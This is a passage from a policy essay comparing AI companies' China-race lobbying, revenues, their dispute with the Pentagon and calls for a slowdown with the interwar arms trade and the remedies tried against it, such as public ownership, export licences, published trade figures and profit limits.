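Werner points to China's $47.5 billion chip fund of May 2024 as one of the country's responses. But it was the third such fund in ten years, and American export controls are a more obvious reason for it than executives' speeches. Chinese policy papers that quoted American companies, or drafts that became more ambitious after a prominent warning, would be better evidence.

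Google's 2017 Go match in China may have mattered more than anything Schmidt said. That spring, its AlphaGo program beat the world's top player in the town of Wuzhen. Schmidt recalled that China's leading computer scientists had all come to watch, and he concluded that they would use the technology for commercial and military purposes. The Chinese government published its national plan within a few months, though it must have started work on it earlier. A company can alarm a rival just by showing what it can do, as Krupp did with its new workshops.

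Werner shares some of the companies' fears, and accepts that they could reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed and Washington were lagging. In August 2024, she thought China was about a year behind. She objects to treating the contest as one that only one side can survive. Schmidt has since urged the two countries to explore limits on AI capabilities while they compete, and some AI companies have called for a slower pace.

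### Do governments need the companies to tell them?

The companies' best defence is that the rivalry is real. China's government announced its AI ambitions in 2017, when the Pentagon was already working on military AI. The directors of the CIA and the FBI, who have far better access to intelligence than OpenAI, have since given their own warnings about Chinese technology. The US government also imposed the 2022 chip controls over the objections of the companies that lost sales. If executives had stopped mentioning China in 2017, much of American policy would probably be the same.

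This defence works better against the claim that companies are the sole cause of an arms race than against the claim that they contribute to one. Officials could be right that China is a rival and still rely on companies to tell them how close China is to catching up or which laws would slow the United States down.

The government's judgement is also becoming harder to distinguish from the industry's. The AI Now Institute notes that several of Trump's appointees came from the industry, including Michael Kratsios, formerly of Scale AI, who ran the White House office that collected the proposals for the Action Plan. An official may have formed a view while working for a company that profits from it and still hold that view on its merits.

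Anthropic proposed that AI companies and intelligence agencies work together systematically to monitor adversaries' capabilities. This makes sense because the companies understand the models better than most spies do. Jack Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, told Congress that the company's researchers had tested DeepSeek's R1 for national security risks. But the Admiralty also had good reason to consult Vickers, its supplier, in 1909. A government that relies on its suppliers to help measure a rival needs a way to check what they report.

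### Which requests succeeded

The administration published its Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Comparing the plan and the decisions around it with the companies' requests gives a rough test of their influence:

| Request | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Faster approval for power plants and data centres | Included it in the plan, having started on energy in January |
| Support for open models | Included it in the plan |
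| Government testing of models | Included it in the plan |
| Relief from state AI laws | Proposed considering states' AI rules when awarding funds; the Senate had just rejected a ban on such rules |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Left it out of the plan |
| Export controls on the H20 | Required a licence in April, then agreed to license sales that summer |
| Tighter limits on chip orders from other countries | Cancelled the whole rule in May |

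Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. That may be true, but the company had an interest in claiming credit. The government had committed to more energy before Anthropic made its submission, which praised that commitment as a "Day 1 priority". Companies most easily got what they wanted where the administration already agreed with them. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary in a database of AI policies, lists removing regulations first among the plan's measures, and Trump had campaigned on doing that.

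Copyright is a better test, because OpenAI had made its most alarming claim about China when arguing about copyright, and Google and Meta wanted much the same policy. The plan didn't mention copyright, which an analysis published by Georgetown Law called a "surprising snub" to the industry. But Trump made the companies' argument himself when he presented the plan, saying that they couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book and that China wasn't doing so, as Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues report in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*. The companies seem to have influenced what he said more than what the government did, at least at that point.

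The Senate was harder to convince, voting 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the moratorium's supporters had also used the China argument. On chips, the companies made conflicting requests. The government cancelled a rule that Anthropic had asked it to toughen and that Google and Nvidia had opposed. It restricted the H20 in April, a few weeks after Anthropic's request, but officials had been considering that restriction for some time, and the government soon reversed it after Nvidia lobbied.

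Requests for money have also met resistance. In November 2025 an OpenAI executive suggested that the government might back loans for its data centres. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the company didn't want guarantees for its data centres, although its March submission had supported guarantees for the industry's infrastructure in general.

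### Were the claims about China accurate?

Like the Admiralty's alarm of 1909, some of the AI companies' claims start from sound facts and arrive at doubtful forecasts.

Schmidt's 2017 forecast was too pessimistic about the American position. Five years later American companies still led, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. His summary of the Chinese plan implied that China would overtake the United States by 2025. It had not done so at the frontier that year, though DeepSeek had come much closer than many Americans expected. His warning that China was gaining on the United States looks more reasonable than his timetable.

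In March 2025 Lehane wrote that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". That was defensible, and he was careful to say that R1 was at best on a par with several American models. His claim about copyright looks weaker now. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and it went on building some of the world's strongest models. This suggests that an AI company can pay a large copyright settlement without losing the race, though it is only a partial test, because the judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use.

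OpenAI's electricity figures were real, but they covered new generating capacity for the entire US and Chinese economies. More than four-fifths of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which produce well below their maximum over a year, and most of the power would go to factories, homes and other users outside AI. The gap in new capacity therefore doesn't measure the gap in power for AI. China's faster building is still an advantage if American data centres have to wait years for a grid connection.

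Anthropic's claim that controls had "effectively constrained" China was hard to reconcile with the alarm about DeepSeek. Clark later explained that DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on Nvidia H800s, which it had probably bought before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. This plausibly explains why the controls hadn't yet stopped DeepSeek. But the argument for controls is difficult to disprove, because supporters can cite weak Chinese models as evidence that controls work and strong ones as evidence that they need tightening.

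Meta's prediction was the most accurate, though not for the reason it gave. By 2026 Chinese start-ups led in open models and rivalled the top American systems, according to a news report carried by the American radio station WDEZ. Andreessen Horowitz claims on its site, a16z, that 80 per cent of developers who build with open AI tools use Chinese ones, but the firm has investments to promote, so its figure needs independent support. Washington had left American open models free to export, so if Chinese companies did set the standard, American restrictions on those models were not the cause. Meta's decision to keep its best model closed probably contributed more.

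The AI companies mostly used true facts about China to argue for laws and subsidies they wanted anyway. Their claims are all less dishonest than the false report meant for Le Figaro, or the discredited story about Japan that the Bath Iron Works helped to spread. Their warnings are harder to dismiss than Mulliner's, because checking the facts doesn't settle whether the laws and subsidies would help. It is also harder to know afterwards who was right. The Admiralty could count German dreadnoughts in 1912, but whether China is "ahead" in AI depends on whether one looks at its best models, its most widely used ones, its chips or its power stations.

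## How AI developers' incentives differ from those of arms makers

AI developers have cited a race with China in many of their requests to Washington, but most of their money comes from businesses. Vickers mostly sold arms, so its directors wanted arms orders. An AI developer that gains from a race between states usually does so through something other than arms orders, and it may have more to lose than an arms maker if the race ends in war.

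### Small military revenues

The Defense Department's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million. That was about 0.4 per cent of Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) in May 2026, which was $47 billion. A run rate is neither audited nor booked annual revenue, but later figures make this one plausible. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $46 billion a year.

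Anthropic reported in its IPO prospectus that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. The military share may differ, because some of those agencies are presumably civilian, and payments from defence contractors that use Anthropic's models may not count as government contracts. In February, President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, so the figure partly reflects his decision rather than the company's preferences.

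OpenAI has published nothing comparable. Its June 2026 filing for a share sale was confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now provided most of its revenue, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, depends more on the state. It told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies were critical to its business, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

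The older firms varied just as much:

| Company | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Under 1% | Revenue from government agency contracts |
| ICI, early 1930s | 1.8% | Turnover from military products |
| Palantir, third quarter of 2026 | 41% | Revenue from the US government, including civilian agencies |
| Krupp, last financial year before the First World War | 54% | Weapons as a share of output |
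| Vickers-Armstrongs, mid-1930s | 68.9% | Arms as a share of business |

A company with a small military share can still warrant suspicion. Military sales were a small part of ICI's business, but its chairman was quite willing to supply both China and Japan. The Nye Committee also found that many large American munitions suppliers did mainly civilian business. One of them, du Pont, had used a poison-gas scare to seek tariffs that protected its civilian products too.

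A company with few military customers has little reason to want a bigger military budget, but it may still want other things that a frightened government can provide. In 2025, for example, AI developers asked for freedom to train on copyrighted books and relief from state laws, which would be worth far more to OpenAI than a $200 million contract. The comparison with Vickers therefore understates AI developers' interest in talking about China, while the comparison with du Pont comes closer.

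### Building before anyone orders

Vickers generally needed a government's order before it laid down a battleship, whereas AI developers build first, with investors' money. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, thezvi notes. It raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

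This lets a developer feed an arms race in a way that Vickers mostly could not. In the two-state model, an arms salesman has to persuade the first state to buy more before the second state responds. A developer can provoke that response without selling to any army, by releasing an AI model that the second state considers dangerous.

The US government's reaction suggests that this could happen. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and patching software vulnerabilities. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the remark from CNBC's reporting. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models worldwide, and the company switched them off for all customers until the department relented. If these commercial products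 alarmed American officials, Chinese officials had at least as much reason for concern. But that is an inference, and confirming that the models changed what China did would require Chinese planning papers or budgets.

Some arms makers, like AI developers, invest before they have orders, but they eventually need governments to buy the results. Krupp's new workshops alarmed the Admiralty before they were full of guns, and Anduril builds weapons in the hope of orders. Anthropic, by contrast, had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Electric Boat's orders slowed when Peru settled with Chile, but if Washington and Beijing settled their differences, most of Anthropic's customers would presumably keep using its product.

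AI developers are also racing each other. Anthropic's central plan is to have its models do more and more of the research behind its next models, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus. That gives the company a strong reason to move quickly even if it doesn't care what China does. Delaisi's rule that an order for one arms maker brings orders to its competitors doesn't carry over to AI developers, because a customer who moves to OpenAI's models may stop paying for Anthropic's.

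Companies that sell computing power gain whichever AI developer wins. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for computing power, although Google builds competing models. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX. These suppliers look more like Vickers, which sold arms to both Chile and Argentina, than the developers do, though their customers are rival companies rather than rival countries.

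The developers' spending could still push them towards governments. Anthropic's commitments could reach $807 billion, according to a tally described in Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. The company can cancel some of these deals but must pay for others whether or not it uses the computing power. Its cloud agreements alone total about $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year. The Pentagon's entire $13.4 billion request for AI and autonomous systems would have covered less than a third of the lower annual figure.

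As long as businesses keep buying from Anthropic, the Pentagon is too small a customer to matter much. But five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so losing even one or two would hurt. If businesses stopped buying, Anthropic would have enormous bills and idle capacity, much as Mulliner had idle machinery. The most tempting remedy might then be to convince a government that it needs far more AI than it had planned to buy.

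### Fear of war and fear of the product

War over Taiwan would be disastrous for an AI developer. Anthropic relies on a handful of companies, mainly East Asian, for its chips and memory (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*). The most important is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic warned investors that a conflict or blockade "could severely disrupt the global supply of advanced chips" and that new factories elsewhere might not help much for years (The Tribune, *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*).

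Vickers made its guns and ships mostly in Britain, so a distant war could bring it orders without threatening its factories. AI developers' interests are more like those of the London bankers who dreaded war in July 1914. But the bankers' fears didn't stop the war, and a company can gain from a rivalry that makes war more likely even if the war itself would hurt it.

Fear of losing Taiwan's chip factories does not make an AI company want fewer weapons. It might lead the company to support a stronger American navy in the Pacific, subsidies for American chip factories or tighter controls on China. Each could be a sensible precaution, and China might respond to each. Shareholders could therefore sincerely want peace while their company supported policies that sped up the race.

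Anthropic could also lose customers if relations with China worsen. *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026) summarises Anthropic's warnings that Washington may restrict dealings with customers linked to China and that Beijing may retaliate against American models. An American AI developer would find it hard to imitate Boeing, which sold aircraft to Canton partly to stimulate sales to Nanking. Yet Anthropic also warned investors that tighter regulation in the West could help competitors in less regulated countries. OpenAI and Meta have made much the same argument to Washington.

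Developers also have a fear that the arms makers of the 1930s did not. Sir Charles Craven of Vickers thought his products no more dangerous than a Christmas cracker. Anthropic, however, warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might act harmfully without human intervention. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. A director who believes that figure has a personal reason for caution, however much revenue the company earns.

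Companies have a legal reason to list every possible danger in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over problems they weren't warned about. Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's prospectus is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

The greater problem is that the company would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one. Share prices can't reflect the risk of extinction either, because nobody would be left to profit from predicting it correctly. And a developer that expects its rivals to build the same systems may conclude that stopping alone would lose it business without making anyone safer. Arms makers have long defended themselves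 by saying that someone else would meet the demand, and that argument is just as hard to dismiss for an AI company deciding alone.

Anthropic's directors have some legal room to act on their fears. The company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. But the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and thezvi points out that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The structure therefore allows the founders to give up profit for safety but does little to require it.

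### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic turned down a demand from the Department of War, its most powerful customer, though the company was not pacifist. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI was of "existential importance" for defending democracies. He claimed that Anthropic had been the first developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used them for intelligence analysis and other work.

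The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei rejected the department's new contract language on 26 February, a day before the deadline set by the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. He said the language had "made virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune (2026).

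Michael later described a much broader refusal, complaining in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's two exceptions. Michael may have been describing the company's standard terms or exaggerating during a lawsuit, and Amodei had his own reasons for making the refusal sound narrow.

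In response, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A California court struck down one designation in August as retaliation for the company's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

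The cost of the refusal is harder to establish. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. S&P Global reported that at a later hearing the company's lawyer gave Rao's estimate as hundreds of millions to multiple billions. Rao was trying to persuade a judge that the harm was serious.

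Most of the feared loss was business from commercial customers. Hegseth had claimed that defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, though most legal experts doubted that the law went that far, according to Fortune (2026). A customer that also sold to the Pentagon might have dropped Anthropic to be safe. A loss of $2 billion or $3 billion would have been 6 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's roughly $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months of the year. But its revenue for the first half was nearly 14 times the figure a year earlier, so the refusal can't have slowed its growth much.

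Earning little from the military may not make an AI developer independent of the government. The Pentagon paid Anthropic very little, yet it could threaten the company's sales to other customers, and in June the Commerce Department briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models. Even a developer with no military contracts would have good reason to keep officials happy.

Competitors took the work. Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, reported that Elon Musk's xAI had already signed an agreement and Google was close to one before Hegseth's deadline. By May the department had brought several other suppliers onto its classified networks. Biddle obtained a contract covering OpenAI's work there but was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies, so their terms can't all be compared with those Anthropic rejected.

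Dozens of researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind filed a brief warning that the designation set a dangerous precedent. They defended a company's right to refuse the work but hadn't offered to refuse it themselves. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's model, Claude, in the war with Iran during the six-month phase-out. As with Google and Project Maven, Anthropic's refusal changed the supplier but probably had little effect on how much AI the armed forces acquired.

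The quarrel is a useful test of the merchants-of-death thesis because the pressure came from the buyer. The thesis predicts that a company will urge a hesitant government to use more weapons. Here the government wanted fewer limits, and the company kept refusing even after officials threatened it with the designation. Vickers would have found it much harder to defy the Admiralty because it depended on arms orders to survive.

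But Anthropic wasn't refusing to take part in a race with China. Banning surveillance of Americans doesn't affect China's strength, and Amodei had offered the armed forces nearly everything else. A company could refuse a few uses on principle and still intensify the rivalry.

The dispute also showed that an AI developer can have more influence over how its product is used than older arms makers had. Once Turkey owned a British gun, its maker couldn't stop Turkish troops from firing it at British soldiers. An AI developer trains the model and may later update it, and the appeals court counted this influence as a reason to uphold the designation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with its special government version after delivery. A developer that keeps some control after a sale can restrain a customer, but a customer that fears this has a reason to buy from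 a more accommodating supplier.

### Calls for a slower pace

The Nye Committee found no munitions company that had supported a proposal to limit arms. Several AI companies, by contrast, have publicly asked for their industry to slow down. In July 2026 companies endorsed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries.

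Anthropic promised to let the evaluators in regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and pledged to do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the Indian news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns.

Anthropic had moved in the other direction earlier in the year, when it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Two days later, however, Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic accepted punishment to keep limits on how the Pentagon used its models.

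The two decisions are easier to reconcile if Anthropic thinks that slowing down works only when its rivals slow down too. thezvi reads the prospectus this way: Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but otherwise expects the whole industry to move together. This is a reasonable position for a company in a race, but it requires little of Anthropic if the others never agree. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available.

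Sceptics suspect that the leading companies want to freeze the competition while they are ahead. Meta, which was behind, saw less need for a general slowdown than OpenAI and Anthropic did, but Musk supported Amodei even though his company xAI was also behind. Anthropic's position was also less comfortable than it looked by late September. According to thezvi, the company had struggled that summer, customers had disliked several of its models, and OpenAI's new model was impressive. Amodei presumably knew that Opus 5.5 was coming, so he may have felt ahead or behind when he wrote. We can't judge a company's sincerity from its place in the race, because a company that is behind can also benefit if its rivals slow down.

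If the biggest AI developers agreed to release models less often, the race would slow down unless companies outside the agreement caught up, even if the developers' motives were selfish. The agreement might protect their profits at their customers' expense, much as the armour makers' ring was supposed to do, and it might also break competition law. But a slowdown that helped the leaders could also reduce the danger.

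The other suspicion is that Amodei's warnings were good publicity for a company about to sell shares. A reputation for caution may well attract business customers and researchers, but the warnings have also given Anthropic's opponents material to use against it. Trump has largely rejected calls for more regulation. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with him cited the company's statements about the dangers of AI when it asked the appeals court not to rehear the case.

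A delay that a company accepts alone is better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a letter, because it gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that it had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express. But "security" might mean protecting the model from thieves as well as protecting the public from the model, and a company afraid of theft would have had purely commercial reasons to wait.

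## Interwar remedies and their equivalents for AI firms

Critics of the arms makers in the 1930s wanted governments to own the factories, license exports, publish trade figures, limit profits or ban sales to countries at war. They did not expect companies to restrain themselves, as Anthropic says it did when it delayed training a model. Governments tried all five measures, usually for several reasons. Their experience gives some idea of what similar rules for AI companies could do.

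### Public ownership

If the state owned the arms factories, no shareholder could profit from a war scare. Four of the seven senators on the Nye Committee wanted the government to own enough shipyards and factories to build all the navy's warships and make its armour, shells and gun forgings, along with the army's powder, rifles, pistols and machine guns. These plants would supply only peacetime needs. If war came, private factories would convert to arms production, using tools the army had bought in advance. The four senators thought that companies would evade any regulation, and that a government that truly controlled a company's foreign dealings would already be managing the company.

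The other three senators, including Vandenberg, feared that public ownership would produce more weapons. Towns with a government arms plant would press Congress to keep it busy, and officials would want high output to hold down the cost of each gun. Tukhachevsky's campaign for Soviet tanks suggests they were right to worry about pressure from inside the state. The majority replied that the government already built half its warships and made the army's rifles, and that no officer had complained of having too many. But that experience came mostly from years of tight budgets, when Congress was unlikely to buy too many weapons from any supplier.

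The majority had better evidence on prices. Between 1926 and 1935 the army's Frankford Arsenal bid for 71 shell orders and undercut every steel company on 35 of them. With the government's cost of inspecting private work included, the arsenal was cheaper on 48. The committee admitted that the arsenal's bids were only a rough guide to its costs. Even so, the comparison shows that a government can check private prices by owning one competing factory, without taking over the industry. Lower prices may also let an army buy more shells.

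France put public ownership into practice with a law of 11 August 1936. The League of Nations' *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938) reproduces the French government's own account of the law. Ministers could expropriate arms factories by decree until March 1937, paying the owners what the plant was worth but no profit. The war and navy ministries took over twelve factories, groups of factories or workshops, including some that belonged to Schneider, Renault and Hotchkiss, and put military engineers in charge. The air ministry had no factories of its own and no staff to run them, so it transferred the property it expropriated from 17 companies to six national aircraft companies, in which the state held most of the shares.

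The French state then became an exporter itself. The national aircraft companies sold abroad through a joint office, and the war ministry planned its own sales organisations. Britain's Royal Commission had foreseen this when it rejected a state monopoly, warning that the profit might go to the taxpayer but "the inducement would remain". The law didn't slow French rearmament either, and the government had not claimed that it would. The government argued when introducing the law that countries could not stop the arms race unless they regulated arms production together.

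An international ban on private manufacture had already failed at Geneva in 1933, partly because countries without arms factories feared losing their supply of weapons. Under the Hague Convention, a neutral state could not sell weapons from its own factories to a country at war, but its private companies could. Persia would accept a ban only if an international body also took over the state factories, and Turkey proposed this. The committee could not agree and passed the question on.

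Even the supporters of these schemes would probably have left AI developers in private hands. The four delegations at Geneva wanted to ban private manufacture of goods obviously meant for war, such as rifles, but not of products that also had civilian uses, such as chemicals. The Nye majority exempted aircraft because their design was still changing rapidly. By either test, a government might nationalise Anduril's drone factory but not Anthropic.

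Governments have started buying shares in technology companies, but with less control than France took when it bought into arms companies. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board. When France bought into a private arms company, it claimed at least two board seats and appointed an agent who could oppose decisions that harmed national defence. A government that owns shares without a say in decisions still gains from higher sales, which gives it one more reason to approve them.

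Most proposals for a state-run AI project have a different purpose from the Nye majority's. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The commission wanted the United States to build it first, and proposed long-term contracts for the leading AI companies. Such a project would intensify the race while keeping the companies in business. Others have suggested a shared international laboratory like CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. This is closer to what Turkey wanted in 1933 and would face a similar difficulty, since each country would have to trust the laboratory with something it might need in a war.

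### Registers and licences

Before 1935 the US government had no general register of arms exporters, so a company like Electric Boat could supply South American rivals without officials having a full record of the sales. Congress changed this with the first Neutrality Act, passed while Nye's committee was still at work. Besides its better-known embargo, the act created the National Munitions Control Board, made up of five cabinet secretaries and chaired by the secretary of state.

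The U.S. *Neutrality Act of August 31, 1935* required every arms manufacturer, importer and exporter to register, pay $500 for a five-year certificate and keep records that the National Munitions Control Board could inspect. They also needed a licence to export or import arms. Federal departments could not buy arms from unregistered companies, which gave the largest suppliers a strong reason to comply. Congress authorised only $25,000 to administer the Act, and the State Department's new office began with two officials.

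But the board had to license any sale by a registered company unless the sale would break American law or a treaty. It could not, for example, have stopped Electric Boat from selling submarines to Peru in peacetime on the grounds that Chile might respond by buying some too. Denmark, a much smaller exporter, was stricter. It told the League of Nations that it licensed arms only for countries that were neither at war nor "in a situation likely to lead to war". That rule came closer to addressing arms races, although officials still had to judge which quarrels were dangerous.

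New York's RAISE Act also relies on registration. Developers of the most capable AI models had to register with the state from November 2026, according to the local broadcaster WXXI News. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. State measures like this one and Illinois's SB 315 could lose their force if Congress grants the relief from state rules that OpenAI requested in 2025.

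The European Union has gone further. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than a set amount of computing power must notify the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test such a model, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and order the model off the market. The American board of 1935 could inspect a company's sales records, but it couldn't test a submarine or forbid its manufacture.

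These AI laws deal with accidents and misuse, whereas the 1935 act dealt with sales. The EU's law exempts AI that is exclusively for military or national security purposes, and New York has little say over what the Pentagon buys. A developer could obey both laws and still sell to two governments hostile to each other, as long as it complied with export controls, which in the United States have focused mainly on chips.

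A register modelled on the 1935 act would list each government and armed force that uses a developer's models. It would be harder to compile than a list of submarine sales, because a foreign ministry can rent a model through a cloud company or download an open one. The army researchers who built ChatBIT from Llama, for example, did so without placing an order with Meta.

### Published figures

Secrecy makes it easier to spread false reports. If Germany could have looked up France's purchases of machine guns, the story meant for Le Figaro would have had little chance of working. In the two-state model, reliable figures would prevent the extra arming that a false report causes.

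Governments tried to provide such figures in the Geneva convention of 17 June 1925. Signatories were to license their arms exports, sell only to governments or with a government's consent, and publish statistics. The convention needed fourteen ratifications and never came into force. Several producing countries made their approval conditional on that of others. Many buyers objected that the convention would reveal their imports while Britain and France could keep making weapons at home in secret.

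The League published a yearbook of the arms trade anyway, from the mid-1920s until 1938, using governments' own statistics. It left out warships and military aircraft and appeared too late to settle a scare that lasted only a few weeks. But it let outsiders check officials' claims. The British Communists used it to challenge Hankey's export figures at the Royal Commission, and their challenge turned out to be right.

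The United States published more detail on its own. The first annual report of the National Munitions Control Board (1937) ran to 82 pages and sold for 15 cents. By law, each report had to name every registered company and give full information about the licences. The US government told the League of Nations in November 1937 that its laws already allowed it to comply with nearly all of the 1925 convention. Other governments were more reluctant. Canada had no objection in principle to collecting manufacturing statistics, but assumed the principal powers would do so too. Hungary refused to take part in any such work until other countries accepted its equal right to arm.

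Nobody publishes a comparable list of military AI contracts. The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 and received heavily redacted copies. An annual report could list each agreement's supplier, purpose and ceiling, along with the amount the Pentagon had paid. That would at least end the confusion between ceilings and spending that makes estimates like the $53 billion of technology contracts hard to use.

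American lobbying law already requires companies to report how much they spend and on which subjects, but not what their lobbyists say. Such a filing in 1927 might have shown that the shipbuilders were paying William Shearer, though it would not have revealed his stories about Britain. Stock-market rules have revealed more about military sales. Anthropic disclosed how little it earned from government contracts because it wanted to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has disclosed nothing similar, and its filing is still confidential.

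Publishing the figures wouldn't always calm a rivalry. If China's leaders overestimate what the Pentagon spends on AI, an accurate total might reassure them, but if they underestimate it, the total would give them a reason to spend more. Contract figures also reveal little about a model's capabilities, which may worry a rival most.

### Limits on profits

The Vinson–Trammell Act of 1934 authorised a larger navy and tried to stop shipbuilders from growing rich on it. It limited profit on warships and naval aircraft to 10 per cent of the contract price, or 11.1 per cent of cost. A company that spent $9 million on a ship could keep $1 million in profit and had to give the Treasury anything above that.

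The formula rewarded higher costs. The same company could keep $1.2 million if it made its costs appear to be $10.8 million. The Nye Committee found that shipbuilders and their suppliers had met soon after the act passed to agree on how to count overheads. The president of Sperry Gyroscope, a navy supplier, told them that if they all followed the same rules, the tax authorities would "have a hard time resisting it". Du Pont wanted to count its federal income tax as a cost. There was also some evidence that the Bath Iron Works had moved $60,000 of expenses from a lighthouse tender to a destroyer.

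Nobody was well placed to stop this, because the Navy didn't examine the shipbuilders' costs and the Treasury received the final figures three or four years after work began. The committee concluded that auditors would have to spend at least three years in each yard and check the civilian work as well. Few ships ordered under the act could have reached their final accounts by the time the committee reported in 1936, so the senators were partly predicting evasion.

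Even a perfectly enforced profit limit would have left shipbuilders with a motive to promote an arms race, because a company that can earn only 10 per cent on each ship can still earn more by selling more ships. The limit would only have made a war scare less profitable than it was when some yards earned over 30 per cent on a cruiser.

The committee's revelations about profits had the unwelcome effect of helping Bethlehem, a steel and shipbuilding company that the government was suing for overcharging during the First World War. A court-appointed official found no fraud in Bethlehem's average profits of 22 per cent, and cited the committee's evidence that shipbuilders had earned even more in peacetime. The Supreme Court also decided for Bethlehem in 1942.

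By then Congress had suspended the Vinson–Trammell limits. In the summer of 1940, after Germany defeated France, Congress had approved or was considering $14.7 billion for defence. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau told legislators that some contractors hesitated to accept orders because they didn't know what the rules would be. *Excess Profits Taxation, 1940* (1940), the record of hearings by the House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees, includes a proposal to replace the special limits with a tax on unusually high profits in every industry and to let companies write off new defence plants over five years. Congress adopted both measures that autumn.

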